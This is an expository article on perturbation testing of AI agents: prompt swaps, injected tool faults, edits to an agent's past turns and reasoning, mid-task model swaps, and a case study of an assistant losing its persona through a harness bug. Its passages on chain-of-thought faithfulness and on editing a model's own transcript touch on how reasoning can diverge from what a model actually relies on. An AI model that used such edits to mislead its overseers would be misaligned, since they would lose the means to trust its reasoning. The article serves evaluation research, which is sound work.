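# Perturbation methods for testing AI agents: prompt swaps, injected errors and mid-task model swaps

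## How an agent works through a task, and what a tester can change partway

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a record of its task so far, chooses an action, such as searching a database or messaging a customer, sees the result, and repeats these steps until the task ends. In a perturbation test, the tester interrupts an agent partway through, changes one thing, and compares what follows with an unchanged run. The tester may change the agent's standing instructions, a tool's answer, something the agent wrote earlier, or the model that produces the next step. Researchers use these tests to learn how well agents recover from errors, and which words, actions and roles an agent treats as its own. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026, though engineers have tested other computer systems in much the same way for decades.

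### One task in ten steps

Customer service makes a convenient example because a whole task fits on a page. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a simulated airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has tools for reading and changing the database, and a second language model plays the customer. The task below is fictional, but its tools, flight and fares come from that airline. A traveller holds an economy seat from Philadelphia to New York on 16 May and wants to leave a day later.

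| Step | What has just arrived | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The traveller's request | A question: what is your user ID? |
| 2 | The user ID | A call to `get_user_details` |
| 3 | A profile with a reservation number | A call to `get_reservation_details` |
| 4 | The booking: flight HAT001, 16 May, economy, $122 | A call to `search_direct_flight` for 17 May |
| 5 | The same flight on 17 May, economy, $189 | A call to `calculate`: 189 − 122 |
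| 6 | 67 | A message: the change costs $67, which card? |
| 7 | The traveller's choice of card | A list of the details, and a request for a yes |
| 8 | "Yes" | A call to `update_reservation_flights` |
| 9 | The updated reservation | A confirmation to the traveller |
| 10 | A question: what did I pay for the change? | "$67" |

Step 7 is there because of a rule in the airline's policy, which is part of the agent's system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed above the conversation. As worded in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the benchmark's successor, the rule requires the agent to list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit yes before making it.

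The software around the model, known as the harness, stores the record, runs the tools and sends each request to the model. At step 8 it sends only the policy, the tool descriptions, and every message, tool call and result since the traveller first wrote. Anthropic's *Working with messages* calls the company's interface "stateless", meaning that a developer always sends the full history, and OpenAI describes each request for text in the same terms. Both companies can now store a conversation on their own servers so the developer needn't resend it, but the model still has to reread it, and OpenAI bills all the earlier text as input again at every turn. This rereading accounts for most of the cost of running an agent. Input made up about 96% of what Yao and colleagues paid per task for an agent built on GPT-4o, mostly because of the long system prompt.

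So at step 10 the model can get the $67 cost of the change only from the transcript. If the harness had changed the agent's quote at step 6 to $17, the model at step 7 would receive $17 as its own earlier quote. Anthropic states that earlier turns under the model's name need not come from the model. The transcript would still contain both fares, though, so a model that redid the subtraction could catch the error.

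### What carries the task forward

Four things carry over from one step to the next. The first is the model's weights, the numbers set in training, which hold its general skills and habits and stay the same throughout. The second is the system prompt, which supplies the rules and usually a role. The third is the transcript, which records what everyone has said and done so far. The part the agent produced, together with the results it got back, is often called its trajectory. The fourth is the state of the outside world, in this case the airline's database.

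Many tests depend on distinguishing the transcript from the database, which are easy to confuse. The agent sees the database only through tool results, which can be wrong or out of date. Nothing in the database has changed up to step 7, so the agent can still correct a mistaken fare by saying so. After step 8 the traveller has a different ticket, and correcting a mistake requires another change to the booking.

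With newer models, the transcript also includes reasoning that the model writes before it acts. How much of this reasoning reaches later steps varies. In the example conversation in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide to GPT-5.5 and related models, the visible text carries over from turn to turn but the reasoning does not. However, OpenAI recommends passing the reasoning back between tool calls.

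### Four changes and what they can reveal

A prompt swap changes the agent's instructions and leaves everything else the same. Suppose the tester deletes the confirmation rule just before step 7. If the agent still asks for confirmation, that behavior must come from its training or from the transcript.

A tool fault changes the information a tool returns to the agent. The flight search at step 5 might return an error message or a plausible but wrong fare of $139. The database still holds the true fare of $189, so if the agent relies on the wrong fare, the airline will charge $67 instead of the $17 the agent promised. The agent could notice the discrepancy in the updated reservation at step 9.

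The tester can edit a past turn to change something the agent wrote, such as the price it quoted at step 6. The tester can also swap the model, so that one with different weights takes over at step 7 with the same prompt, transcript and database. The tester can then see which of the agent's habits came from the old model and which the record alone can sustain.

In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to pick its next action. Text is on-policy if the model produced it in this run, and off-policy if a person or another model wrote or edited it. If a tester edits a price in the agent's history, the sentence containing it becomes off-policy while the rest stays on-policy. After a model swap, everything the agent has written so far is off-policy for the new model, although the transcript still labels it as the agent's own.

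Recovery means reaching, after a perturbation, the outcome that the same agent reaches without it. This is easy to score in the airline tasks because Yao and colleagues compare the final database with the one correct result and check that the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. They point out that an agent can pass these checks after making a change the customer never confirmed, so a tester has to decide beforehand whether recovery requires only the right ticket or also that the agent followed the rules to get it. The tester also needs to know how often the same agent succeeds without the perturbation. GPT-4o solved only about 35% of the airline tasks in 2024, and when most runs fail anyway, a tester learns very little from a failure after a perturbation.

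Here, an agent's self-model means the part of its behaviour that depends on which words, actions, role and abilities it treats as its own. The term does not imply consciousness. A tester can measure the self-model by keeping content fixed and changing only its apparent source. For example, the tester can put the sentence "the change costs $17" in the agent's own message, the traveller's message or a tool result. If the agent corrects the sentence more often in one place than another, its behaviour depends on the apparent source, and the difference between the correction rates measures how much. The tester can run a similar test on abilities by removing the rebooking tool after step 6 and checking whether the agent still offers to rebook.

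A tester's freedom to make these changes now depends on the provider. Anthropic used to encourage developers to write the opening words of the model's reply, a technique it called prefilling in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. On Claude Fable 5.1, such a request returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Anthropic also returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form for the harness to send back. Under a newer restriction, described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface rejects a request if the system prompt, the tools or any message before a piece of reasoning has changed, unless the developer agrees to drop that reasoning. The aim is to stop rivals from extracting the reasoning to train their own models. The restriction applies to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several models and, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026),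 to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

Some perturbations therefore also remove the agent's reasoning. Editing step 6 removes any reasoning that came after it, and changing the system prompt, which comes before everything else, removes all of it. The comparison is fair only if the untouched run loses the same reasoning. Adding a false tool result as the newest message avoids this problem because it leaves the earlier record unchanged. Switching a conversation from Claude Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 keeps its reasoning, but switching from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 loses it. The interface returns no error when this happens and, according to Anthropic's developer guide to preserved thinking, leaves out what the new model cannot read.

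### Where the method comes from

Engineers were deliberately injecting faults into computers long before language models existed. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) reasoned that faults are the proper input to a fault-tolerance mechanism, so a tester should supply them. They described an experiment by four sets: the faults injected, the system's activity at the time, the readouts collected, and the measures computed from those readouts. They also distinguished whether a fault becomes active, whether the system detects the error, and whether it goes on to deliver proper service.

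These distinctions apply to agents almost unchanged. A false fare at step 5 never becomes active if the traveller changes their mind and hangs up, so that run doesn't test recovery. An agent may remark on the odd fare and still book wrongly, or it may book correctly without noticing the error. Arlat and colleagues saw the second outcome in their hardware and found it hard to diagnose.

*Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes how researchers exposed chips to heavy-ion radiation, forced currents onto their pins and used software to corrupt memory. Netflix later applied fault injection to live services. *Chaos Engineering* (2017) describes Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down virtual machines that are serving customers, to give engineers a reason to build services that survive the loss. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) describes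 a platform that generates and runs such experiments automatically.

For language models, the closest precedent is an experiment on written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the steps a model writes before answering affect its answer. They collected reasoning from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests, had another model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, and let the original model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

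The effect of the mistakes varied widely across tests. Roughly half the answers changed on a test of algebra word problems, and about 7% changed on the easier of two sets of school science questions, averaged over the places where a mistake could fall. The model already scored 96% on the science questions without writing any reasoning, so the text that the researchers were corrupting was mostly unnecessary.

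Lanham and colleagues counted a changed answer as a good sign, because it meant that the model was using its reasoning. For someone testing recovery, the same change is a failure. An unchanged answer is ambiguous for both purposes, since the model may have repaired the mistake or may never have relied on the sentence. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) moved the method closer to recovery testing by shifting a number by up to three in hand-checked reasoning and measuring how the model dealt with the error. The technique is still in use, for instance in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which pairs it with measurements of the model's internal states. In these studies the model only produced text, so an injected error could spoil an answer but could not lead to an action such as rebooking a flight.

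### Why undisturbed runs cannot answer the same questions

An error's effects are easier to isolate when a tester injects it than when it occurs naturally, though collecting ordinary transcripts and looking for mistakes takes less work. Hsueh and colleagues had already pointed out that errors are infrequent in working systems, and that conditions vary so widely that the statistics are hard to trust. With agents, natural errors also cluster in difficult tasks. If agents that misquote a fare tend to end with the wrong booking, the misquote may be to blame, or a complicated itinerary may have caused both. When the tester chooses where to insert the misquote, the itinerary can't have caused it.

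Questions about an agent's self-model are even harder to answer by observation alone. In an undisturbed run, the agent wrote everything that appears under its name, so the tester never sees a case where the same words appear under its name but came from someone else.

A tester also cannot tell from a successful transcript alone what the agent relied on. Yao and colleagues found this when they ran their agents with the policy missing from the system prompt from the start. On a companion set of shop tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that it had mostly relied on common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, its rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The weaker GPT-3.5 fell only from 10.8% to 9.6% on the airline tasks, apparently because it could not use the rules even when it had them.

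Observation still has one advantage because, as Hsueh and colleagues noted, fault injection covers only the faults an engineer thinks to imitate and cannot give the average time between real failures. A tester can inject a false fare at step 5 to see what an agent does with it, but only the records of deployed agents can show how often real airline systems return false fares.

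## How a mid-task test is set up and compared with an untouched run

A mid-task test compares two sets of runs that start from the same saved moment, the fork point. Suppose a tester wants to know what a wrong fare does to the airline agent. The test has five steps:

1. The agent works undisturbed until the flight search returns its result at step 5.
2. The tester saves the transcript and the airline's database.
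3. The tester makes many copies of both, and in half of them changes the fare from $189 to $139.
4. The model continues from each copy until the task ends.
5. A scorer who does not know which copies contain the false fare marks every ending by the same rule.

The tester then estimates a difference between two averages:

effect at s = E[Y | s, changed record] − E[Y | s, original record]

Here s is the saved state, Y is a run's score (for example, 1 for the right ticket at the quoted price and 0 for anything else), and E is the average over all the ways the run might continue. If 30 of 50 untouched continuations succeed and 20 of 50 changed ones do, the estimated effect is a drop of 20 percentage points.

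This difference is the causal effect of the false fare at state s, because both sets of runs share the same past, including any luck the agent had, and the tester decides which copies get the false fare. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) applies the design to a physics simulator and bases its causal claim on the two branches having a bit-identical past. Its snapshots record where objects are and how long they have been touching, because many levels require sustained contact.

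The result applies only to s. In another conversation, the traveller might already have mentioned the true price, and the false fare might do no harm. To learn about rebooking tasks in general, the tester has to fork many of them and average the effects. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does something similar for search agents. It deletes one of the ten documents a search returned, lets the agent carry on, and repeats this for every document at every search step.

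One continuation in each arm is not enough, because a model can continue differently from the same state. In an example from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses forks to train coding agents, one run opened a test file early and went on to fix a numerical bug, while a second run from the same point opened the documentation and failed. According to the paper, one such pair does not establish what the choice caused.

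The untouched continuations also have to be fresh runs. Comparing the changed runs with the original run takes fewer runs, but the original's outcome was partly due to chance. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses this comparison in a tool for finding the step that caused a failure. Shah notes that redrawing an early, irrelevant step also redraws everything after it, so the step appears to matter. To correct for this, the tool attributes the failure to the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero.

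*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) uses an artificial four-step agent to show how misleading it can be to compare a changed run with the original run. One step, a retrieval, returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The last step copies that value 90% of the time, and the outcome is the average of the two values. The other two steps don't affect the outcome. In a run where the outcome was 1, redrawing the retrieval lowers the average outcome to 0.5, but so does redrawing the irrelevant step before it, because the retrieval is then rerun too. Comparing with fresh untouched runs distinguishes the two steps. Continuing from just after the irrelevant step gives an average of 0.5 with or without the redraw, so that step's effect is zero. Continuing from just after the retrieval gives 0.95 untouched and 0.5 redrawn, an effect of −0.45.

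Blind scoring is harder when the scorer must judge whether the agent noticed a problem than when a program can check the final database. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) had a language model judge this from one tool call, its result and the agent's next words, with no label for the condition. Its yes-or-no judgements matched Kraishan's own on 85.9% of 92 trials. The blinding was only partial, because a model that reads an explicit error message can guess that something was injected.

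### Restoring the environment

Rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update, as Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planarian*. If a tester forks the airline task after step 8 and restores only the transcript, the first continuation may cancel the new ticket, and the second will then find no ticket. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports a similar problem in some widely used frameworks for coding agents, which reset an agent's files with the version-control program Git but not its running processes, so the two no longer match.

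Guo and colleagues built a system that saves files and processes together. For outside services, which may offer no way to save their state, it records how to reverse each change, for example by keeping the original values of any database rows the agent overwrites. This adds about 3% to running time. The system can't undo actions that have no reversing action, such as sending an email.

Many testers use simulated tools instead, but Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, notes that a list of canned answers fails once the agent asks something that is not on the list. An agent that doubts a fare is likely to make extra searches, so this would happen mostly in the runs where the agent was investigating the error.

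The perturbation should also leave the environment consistent. When Kraishan corrupts a tool's answer, the tool still does its work correctly and only the returned value is wrong. Before collecting data, Kraishan ran a self-test on every task to check that the clean condition never produced a fault, that each fault fired exactly once and no earlier than planned, and that a corrupted value kept its data type.

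### When to intervene and what to change

The simplest way to time a mid-task change is to make it at a fixed step, but the tenth step may be near the end of one task and near the start of another. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) therefore set its model swaps at percentiles of the starting model's usual run length. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used sequences of linked tasks and swapped models after about 25%, 50% or 75% of each sequence. It scored swapped and unswapped runs on the same tasks after the swap point.

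Kraishan injected each fault at the first eligible call after the midpoint, defined as half the number of user turns. An agent often makes several calls per turn, so the faults came early. The median fault hit the third call, in tasks whose reference solutions had a median of seven calls. Timeouts and corrupted values typically arrived at step 2, and missing tools and renamed parameters at step 5, because the latter could be injected only when the agent called a particular tool. Comparing the two groups therefore mixes the effect of the kind of fault with the effect of its timing.

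A tester also has to choose how long the change lasts. If one flight search returns the wrong fare, the agent can recover by searching again, but if every search returns it, searching again seems to confirm the error and the agent needs other evidence. Kraishan's faults occur only once, so recovery is always possible. A changed system prompt normally lasts for the rest of the task.

Changing only one thing at a time is difficult. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested whether agents respond better to a tool error when it appears in a user message. Their first version moved the error and also deleted the failed call from the record, so either change could explain the result. A second study kept the wording fixed and added a condition that left the failed call in place. Summaries pose the same problem because they change length, wording and format together.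 *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a study of handoffs between agents, partly avoided this problem by using the same 64 saved texts in both arms, so that a newly written summary couldn't account for the difference.

An accidental change can be as small as an extra line break or an updated date in the system prompt. Woo and colleagues guarded against such changes by comparing payloads, the exact text that reaches the model, byte for byte. They checked 270 conversations against the code that defined the experimental conditions. They also confirmed that requests without an error came out the same whether or not their software layer was present.

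### Sham controls

Stopping an agent and reloading its transcript can affect the agent even if the tester edits nothing, since the reload might drop hidden reasoning or reformat a message. A sham perturbation puts a run through the same procedure without making the change being tested. For an edited transcript, the sham is to save and reload the transcript unedited. For a model swap, it is to hand the task to another copy of the same model. If the sham runs differ from uninterrupted runs, the procedure itself has an effect, and the tester should compare the perturbed runs with the sham runs.

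A self-swap will rarely show a difference of exactly zero. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, imagine a tester who compares two models without knowing they are identical copies. The copies disagree on some prompts by chance, so the tester may need many answers to conclude that they are equally accurate.

For an edit to a model's reasoning, the sham can be an edit that keeps the meaning. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used reasoning that described a file as locked. The researchers put the word in capitals for the sham and replaced it with its opposite for the real edit. For Qwen3-8B, a score for how firmly the model treated the file as locked fell from 8.8 to 8.3 after the sham and to 2.5 after the real edit. In one case, however, the capitals did change a complete command. *Thought Branches* (2025) used a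 sham to control for where an edit was made. Its researchers inserted sentences at points in a model's reasoning that they had identified as important, then repeated the insertions at random points.

Choi and colleagues compare a model that inherits another model's history with the same model working from its own. The two histories may differ in content as well as in which model produced them, since the models may have bought different products. The researchers repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs with the same successes and failures before the swap, but acknowledge that this does not make the histories identical. Giving the model a history from another of its own runs would be a useful extra control.

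### Runs that never meet the change

Some runs end before the planned swap, and some agents never call the tool that was set to fail. Dropping those runs can make a perturbation appear to have an effect when it has none. In this invented example, a tester plans to swap models at step 10, and the swap has no effect.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 100 | 200 |
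| Success without a swap | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Tasks still running at step 10 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Success among those tasks | 90% | 30% | 40% |

The fair comparison for the swapped runs is with untouched runs of the same 120 tasks. Most of the easy tasks finish before step 10, so the swapped runs are mainly hard ones, and comparing their 40% with the 60% for all untouched runs would wrongly attribute the whole 20-point gap to the swap. To compare like with like, Ganz and colleagues included only tasks where the switch happened under every handoff method they tested, and scored the single-model baselines on those same tasks. They left out late switch points because too few tasks lasted that long.

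Kraishan excluded 226 of 1,920 trials because the fault never fired. Timeouts fired in 99% of their trials, but the missing-tool fault fired in only 71%, so the missing-tool results come only from runs in which the agent's choices triggered the fault. Keeping every trial would avoid this selection but make the measured effect smaller. If a fault lowers success by 20 points when it fires, and it fires in 71% of runs, success across all runs falls by about 14 points.

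Forking solves the problem if the tester selects states before making the change and keeps every continuation. In the airline test, each copy already contains a search result for the tester to alter, so the false fare always reaches the agent. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* follows the same principle. The researchers checked beforehand that the model could spot the relevant constraint when it had the full context. All 1,296 main episodes passed this check, and the researchers kept all of them whatever happened later.

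### How many runs a test needs

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of untouched runs and a perturbation lowers this to 50%. With 50 independent runs in each arm, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, as large as the effect itself. The usual formula for the number of runs per arm is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The middle bracket adds the variances of a single pass-or-fail result in each arm. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so the tester needs roughly 390 runs in each arm.

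Pairing runs at fork points can reduce this, because some of the variance comes from certain states being easier than others. Suppose the perturbation lowers the chance of success from 90% to 80% at half the fork points and from 30% to 20% at the other half. The averages are still 60% and 50%. Comparing each changed run with an untouched run from the same fork cancels out the difference in difficulty, so the bracket shrinks from 0.49 to 0.31 and about 240 pairs are enough.

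The saving can be larger with real agents. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding agent, run eight times on each of 128 tasks, never solved 83 of them and solved 10 every time. Within-task variance was only 34% of the variance that the standard formula assumes. But the 83 unsolved tasks could not reveal any harm from a perturbation.

Running more continuations from the same few forks also has a limit. If the true effect varies across tasks with standard deviation τ, and the tester takes one fork from each of M tasks with n continuations per arm, the variance of the estimated average effect is

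τ²/M + v/(M × n)

where v is the sum of the two arms' run-to-run variances. More continuations reduce only the second term. With 25 tasks and a τ of 20 points, the standard error stays above 4 points however many continuations the tester runs.

For the same reason, the tester should calculate uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each task together, recalculates the effect, and repeats this thousands of times. Kraishan resamples the 24 tasks behind the 1,694 analysed trials, because treating the trials as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) resamples its tasks first, then the three runs within each task. Resampling only the runs gave a narrow interval for Claude Sonnet 5.5's average score, 0.305 to 0.326, but it applies only to the benchmark's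 own 26 tasks.

A test's result can depend on a few sources. In one test on real coding histories, Woo and colleagues compared two ways of presenting an error and found a difference with a p-value of 0.027. The 90 items per condition came from 30 failure points in only six sessions, and leaving out one session raised the p-value to as much as 0.077.

### How much agents vary between identical runs

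*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) has the largest set of repeated runs, with 60,000 runs of coding agents built on Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2. The researchers repeated each setup ten times on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst scores from the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The researchers calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine full passes through the benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

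The runs usually began to differ within the first 1% of their length. In one pair, a Qwen3-32B agent produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) in both runs, then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Average scores can hide this variation. *ComponentBench* (2026) and *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) test agents that operate graphical interfaces, while *GameLogicBench* (2026) and *AgentLens* (2026) test coding agents. The table gives the share of tasks on which identical runs had different outcomes.

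| Benchmark | Model | Runs per task | Tasks with mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ComponentBench* | GPT-5 mini | 2 | 17% |
| *GUI-HARVEST* | Several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 12–20% |
| *GameLogicBench* | Qwen-3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, Kimi-K3 | 3 | 26–36% |
| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1 | 5 | 50% |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | A small coding model | 8 | 27% |

GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in both runs because the tasks it gained in the second offset those it lost. The rows should not be read as a ranking of the benchmarks, since more runs give more chances to see a difference. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns its usual answer 90% of the time. Three runs of that system all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs only 43%.

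How often outcomes are mixed depends on the model as well as the task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found mixed outcomes on 18% of 50 tasks for one model and 46% of the same tasks for another. Runs can also differ in whether the agent finishes. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran science agents five times in each of 432 setups on four tasks. In 42% of cases, the agent submitted an answer in some runs but not in others. They recommend about five repeats for comparing setups, though a tester looking for a small effect will need more.

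The variation a tester sees also depends on what counts as the outcome. In Khatchadourian's data-repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case it quarantined a faulty record all three times but called the tool for alerting a human only once. Comparing whole environments can also show a lot of variation. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

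### Exact replay and sampled runs

Most of this noise would disappear if an agent repeated itself exactly. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero does not achieve this. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at normal settings. Mahale cites an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which one prompt, run 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at the 103rd. The answers varied because a server handles requests in batches, and its arithmetic changes slightly with the load. Software that removes this dependence made all 1,000 answers identical, but a new graphics chip or software version can still change the output.

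Testers can also get exact repetition by storing the model's answers. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) files each answer under a fingerprint of the full request and returns it when the same request comes again. In its strict mode, it stops at the first event that differs from the record. Stored answers let a tester return to the fork point without running the model again. But once the fare has changed, the next request has no stored answer, so the model has to run live.

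Woo and colleagues used an engine that always produces the same output for the same input. In their second study, all 630 synthetic conversations they reran matched token for token. Any difference between two such runs from the same fork must come from the change, so one run per arm is enough at each fork. However, the result covers only one way of continuing. They note that they did not measure sampled output, which users often get, and that rerunning an identical prompt adds no evidence, so more evidence has to come from new tasks.

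Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that sharing random numbers between the two arms leaves the expected difference in benchmark scores unchanged, and makes the estimate more precise if the arms tend to succeed and fail together. They needed up to 75% fewer samples on knowledge, maths and coding questions. An agent would probably benefit less, because its two runs soon contain different text. In Mahale's simulations, the simplest way of sharing random numbers could leave the two arms choosing the same next token less than 1% of the time. Fixing the randomness can also hide a real effect. In about one in ten runs of the four-step example, the last step reverses the retrieval instead of copying it. The retrieval's two influences then cancel, and its measured effect is exactly zero.

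Testers of commercial models usually have to rely on sampled runs because they don't control the servers and, as Shah notes, some of the newest models don't accept a temperature setting. Shah's tool therefore reports how often a replayed agent takes the same action as before. Mahale recommends replaying unedited runs to measure how much they differ, and reporting no effect smaller than that difference.

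## Experiments that change or remove the system prompt

A tester can remove an agent's system prompt, or replace the persona it describes or the goal it sets. A tester can also leave the old prompt in place and add a new instruction below it. The model's input then contains both and shows which came later.

An edit to the prompt itself gives the model no such clue. Suppose the airline agent's prompt tells it to find the cheapest flight, and just before step 7 the tester changes "cheapest" to "earliest". The transcript below the new prompt shows the agent comparing fares and never checking departure times. Nothing in it shows that the instructions changed, so the agent seems to have been ignoring them all along. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) made a swap like this in a stock-trading simulation, changing the goal from high profits to low carbon emissions. One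 agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!", although it had been trading for profit because the earlier prompt told it to.

A system prompt often contains several kinds of instructions, so replacing it to change one may remove others. In Anthropic's software for building agents, a developer can add instructions to the standard prompt of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, or replace it with a custom prompt. According to Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts*, the software sends only the developer's text when the prompt is custom. A tester who replaces the standard prompt with a one-line persona therefore also removes its security and safety instructions, and their absence could explain any change in behaviour.

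### Paul and the missing persona

Paul, an always-on personal assistant, ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in a customised version of the OpenClaw harness. The harness sent the agent automated "heartbeat" messages so that it would keep checking for things to do, and the agent acknowledged these with a fixed code word. In February 2026 the agent answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as someone else and denying that it could message its user on Discord, the chat service they were using. The user objected, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the agent went back to talking as Paul.

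Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that a long run of automated heartbeat exchanges had crowded out the persona. He tested this on the model involved in the incident, keeping the persona in the system prompt throughout. None of the 46 probes produced a failure, even when he replayed the original conversation word for word.

The cause was a software fault that amounted to an accidental prompt swap. The harness added the persona to the system prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one, so every later turn ran without it. Fraile Navarro confirmed this by logging the requests. The system prompt had 44,654 characters on the first turn and only 27,478 on the second, although all 21 messages of history were still there. The missing text held the persona, the heartbeat instructions and the details of the chat channel.

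In the main experiment, Fraile Navarro sent the persona either on every turn or only on the first, and crossed this with 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before the user's greeting. He counted three kinds of failure: using the heartbeat code word in a reply to a human, failing to recognise the chat channel, and "identity dissociation", such as treating Paul as another person. A model from a different company judged the last two without knowing the condition, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of a human who didn't know it either.

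| Heartbeats | Persona on every turn: any failure | Persona on first turn only: any failure | Persona on first turn only: identity dissociation | Persona on first turn only: reply was just the code word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 7 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 15 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
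| Total | 0 of 20 | 37 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

One heartbeat was enough to cause the failure. Adding more did not raise the failure rate, but it changed how the agent failed. After one heartbeat the agent often sent only the code word, while after fifteen it explained in full sentences that the message was for Paul.

Removing the persona prompt was not enough to make agents dissociate. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a human exchange full of references to the persona, then resumed the session without the persona prompt. None of 20 agents dissociated. The transcript could apparently keep the role going for at least one more turn. But the friendly exchange came from a human and also said much more about Paul than a heartbeat did, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

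Restoring the prompt reversed the effect. When the persona was restored at the greeting, all 10 agents answered as Paul, and another 10 did so without the line naming Discord as the channel. In five other sessions, the persona was present at first, removed for one turn and then restored. All five agents treated Paul as someone else while it was absent and spoke as Paul once it was restored. This is strong evidence that the prompt caused the change, because the rest of the conversation was still in the record.

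### Represented and enacted identity

The user's objection had seemed to fix the original agent, so Fraile Navarro sent the same objection to the 37 agents that had failed. Only 13 resumed ordinary conversation. One of the other 24 described the objection as "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me."

He then asked agents that had recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had received the persona on every turn. Most of the recovered agents said they were Claude, and four described Paul as a label or the name of the bot. In a separate test, he removed the name "Paul" from the greeting. None of the 10 agents without the persona prompt dissociated, but all 10 said they were Claude when he asked, so the name in the greeting had exposed a change that had already happened.

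Fraile Navarro describes this as a difference between represented and enacted identity. An identity is represented if the record contains information about it, and enacted if it is the one the agent means by "I". The recovered agents could still read about Paul in their history and chat in a way that fitted it, while answering as Claude.

The 1 in 18 and 17 in 17 figures depend on a coding scheme that he revised after his coders disagreed. Agents with the persona prompt typically gave answers like "Paul Opus 4.5 under the hood", which name both the persona and the model. Under the original scheme, three model coders counted between 6 and 17 of these 17 agents as identifying with Paul. A stricter scheme, which counted only answers that didn't mention the model, gave zero in both groups. Under the final scheme, coders judged which identity the agent claimed as itself and which it treated as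 a label or a component, and all three agreed on every answer. The revision probably didn't create the result, since the two groups already differed under the original scheme for every coder. The registered judge for that scheme counted 15 of the 17 agents with the persona prompt and none of the 18 others.

The study is also limited to one model in one harness, with few sessions per condition. Even 0 failures in 20 sessions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The heartbeats also came in quick succession, whereas a deployed agent might receive them over days.

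It is also unclear why the agents became Claude in particular. Fraile Navarro suggests that the persona prompt keeps the model from taking on an identity it learned in training. But the 27,478 characters that remained were the harness's prompt, and the harness's identity is also Claude, so training and the remaining prompt could both have led the agents to identify as Claude. A tester could separate the two effects by leaving a prompt that names neither Paul nor Claude, or by using a model whose trained name differs from the one in the harness.

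### Removing a persona at a single decision

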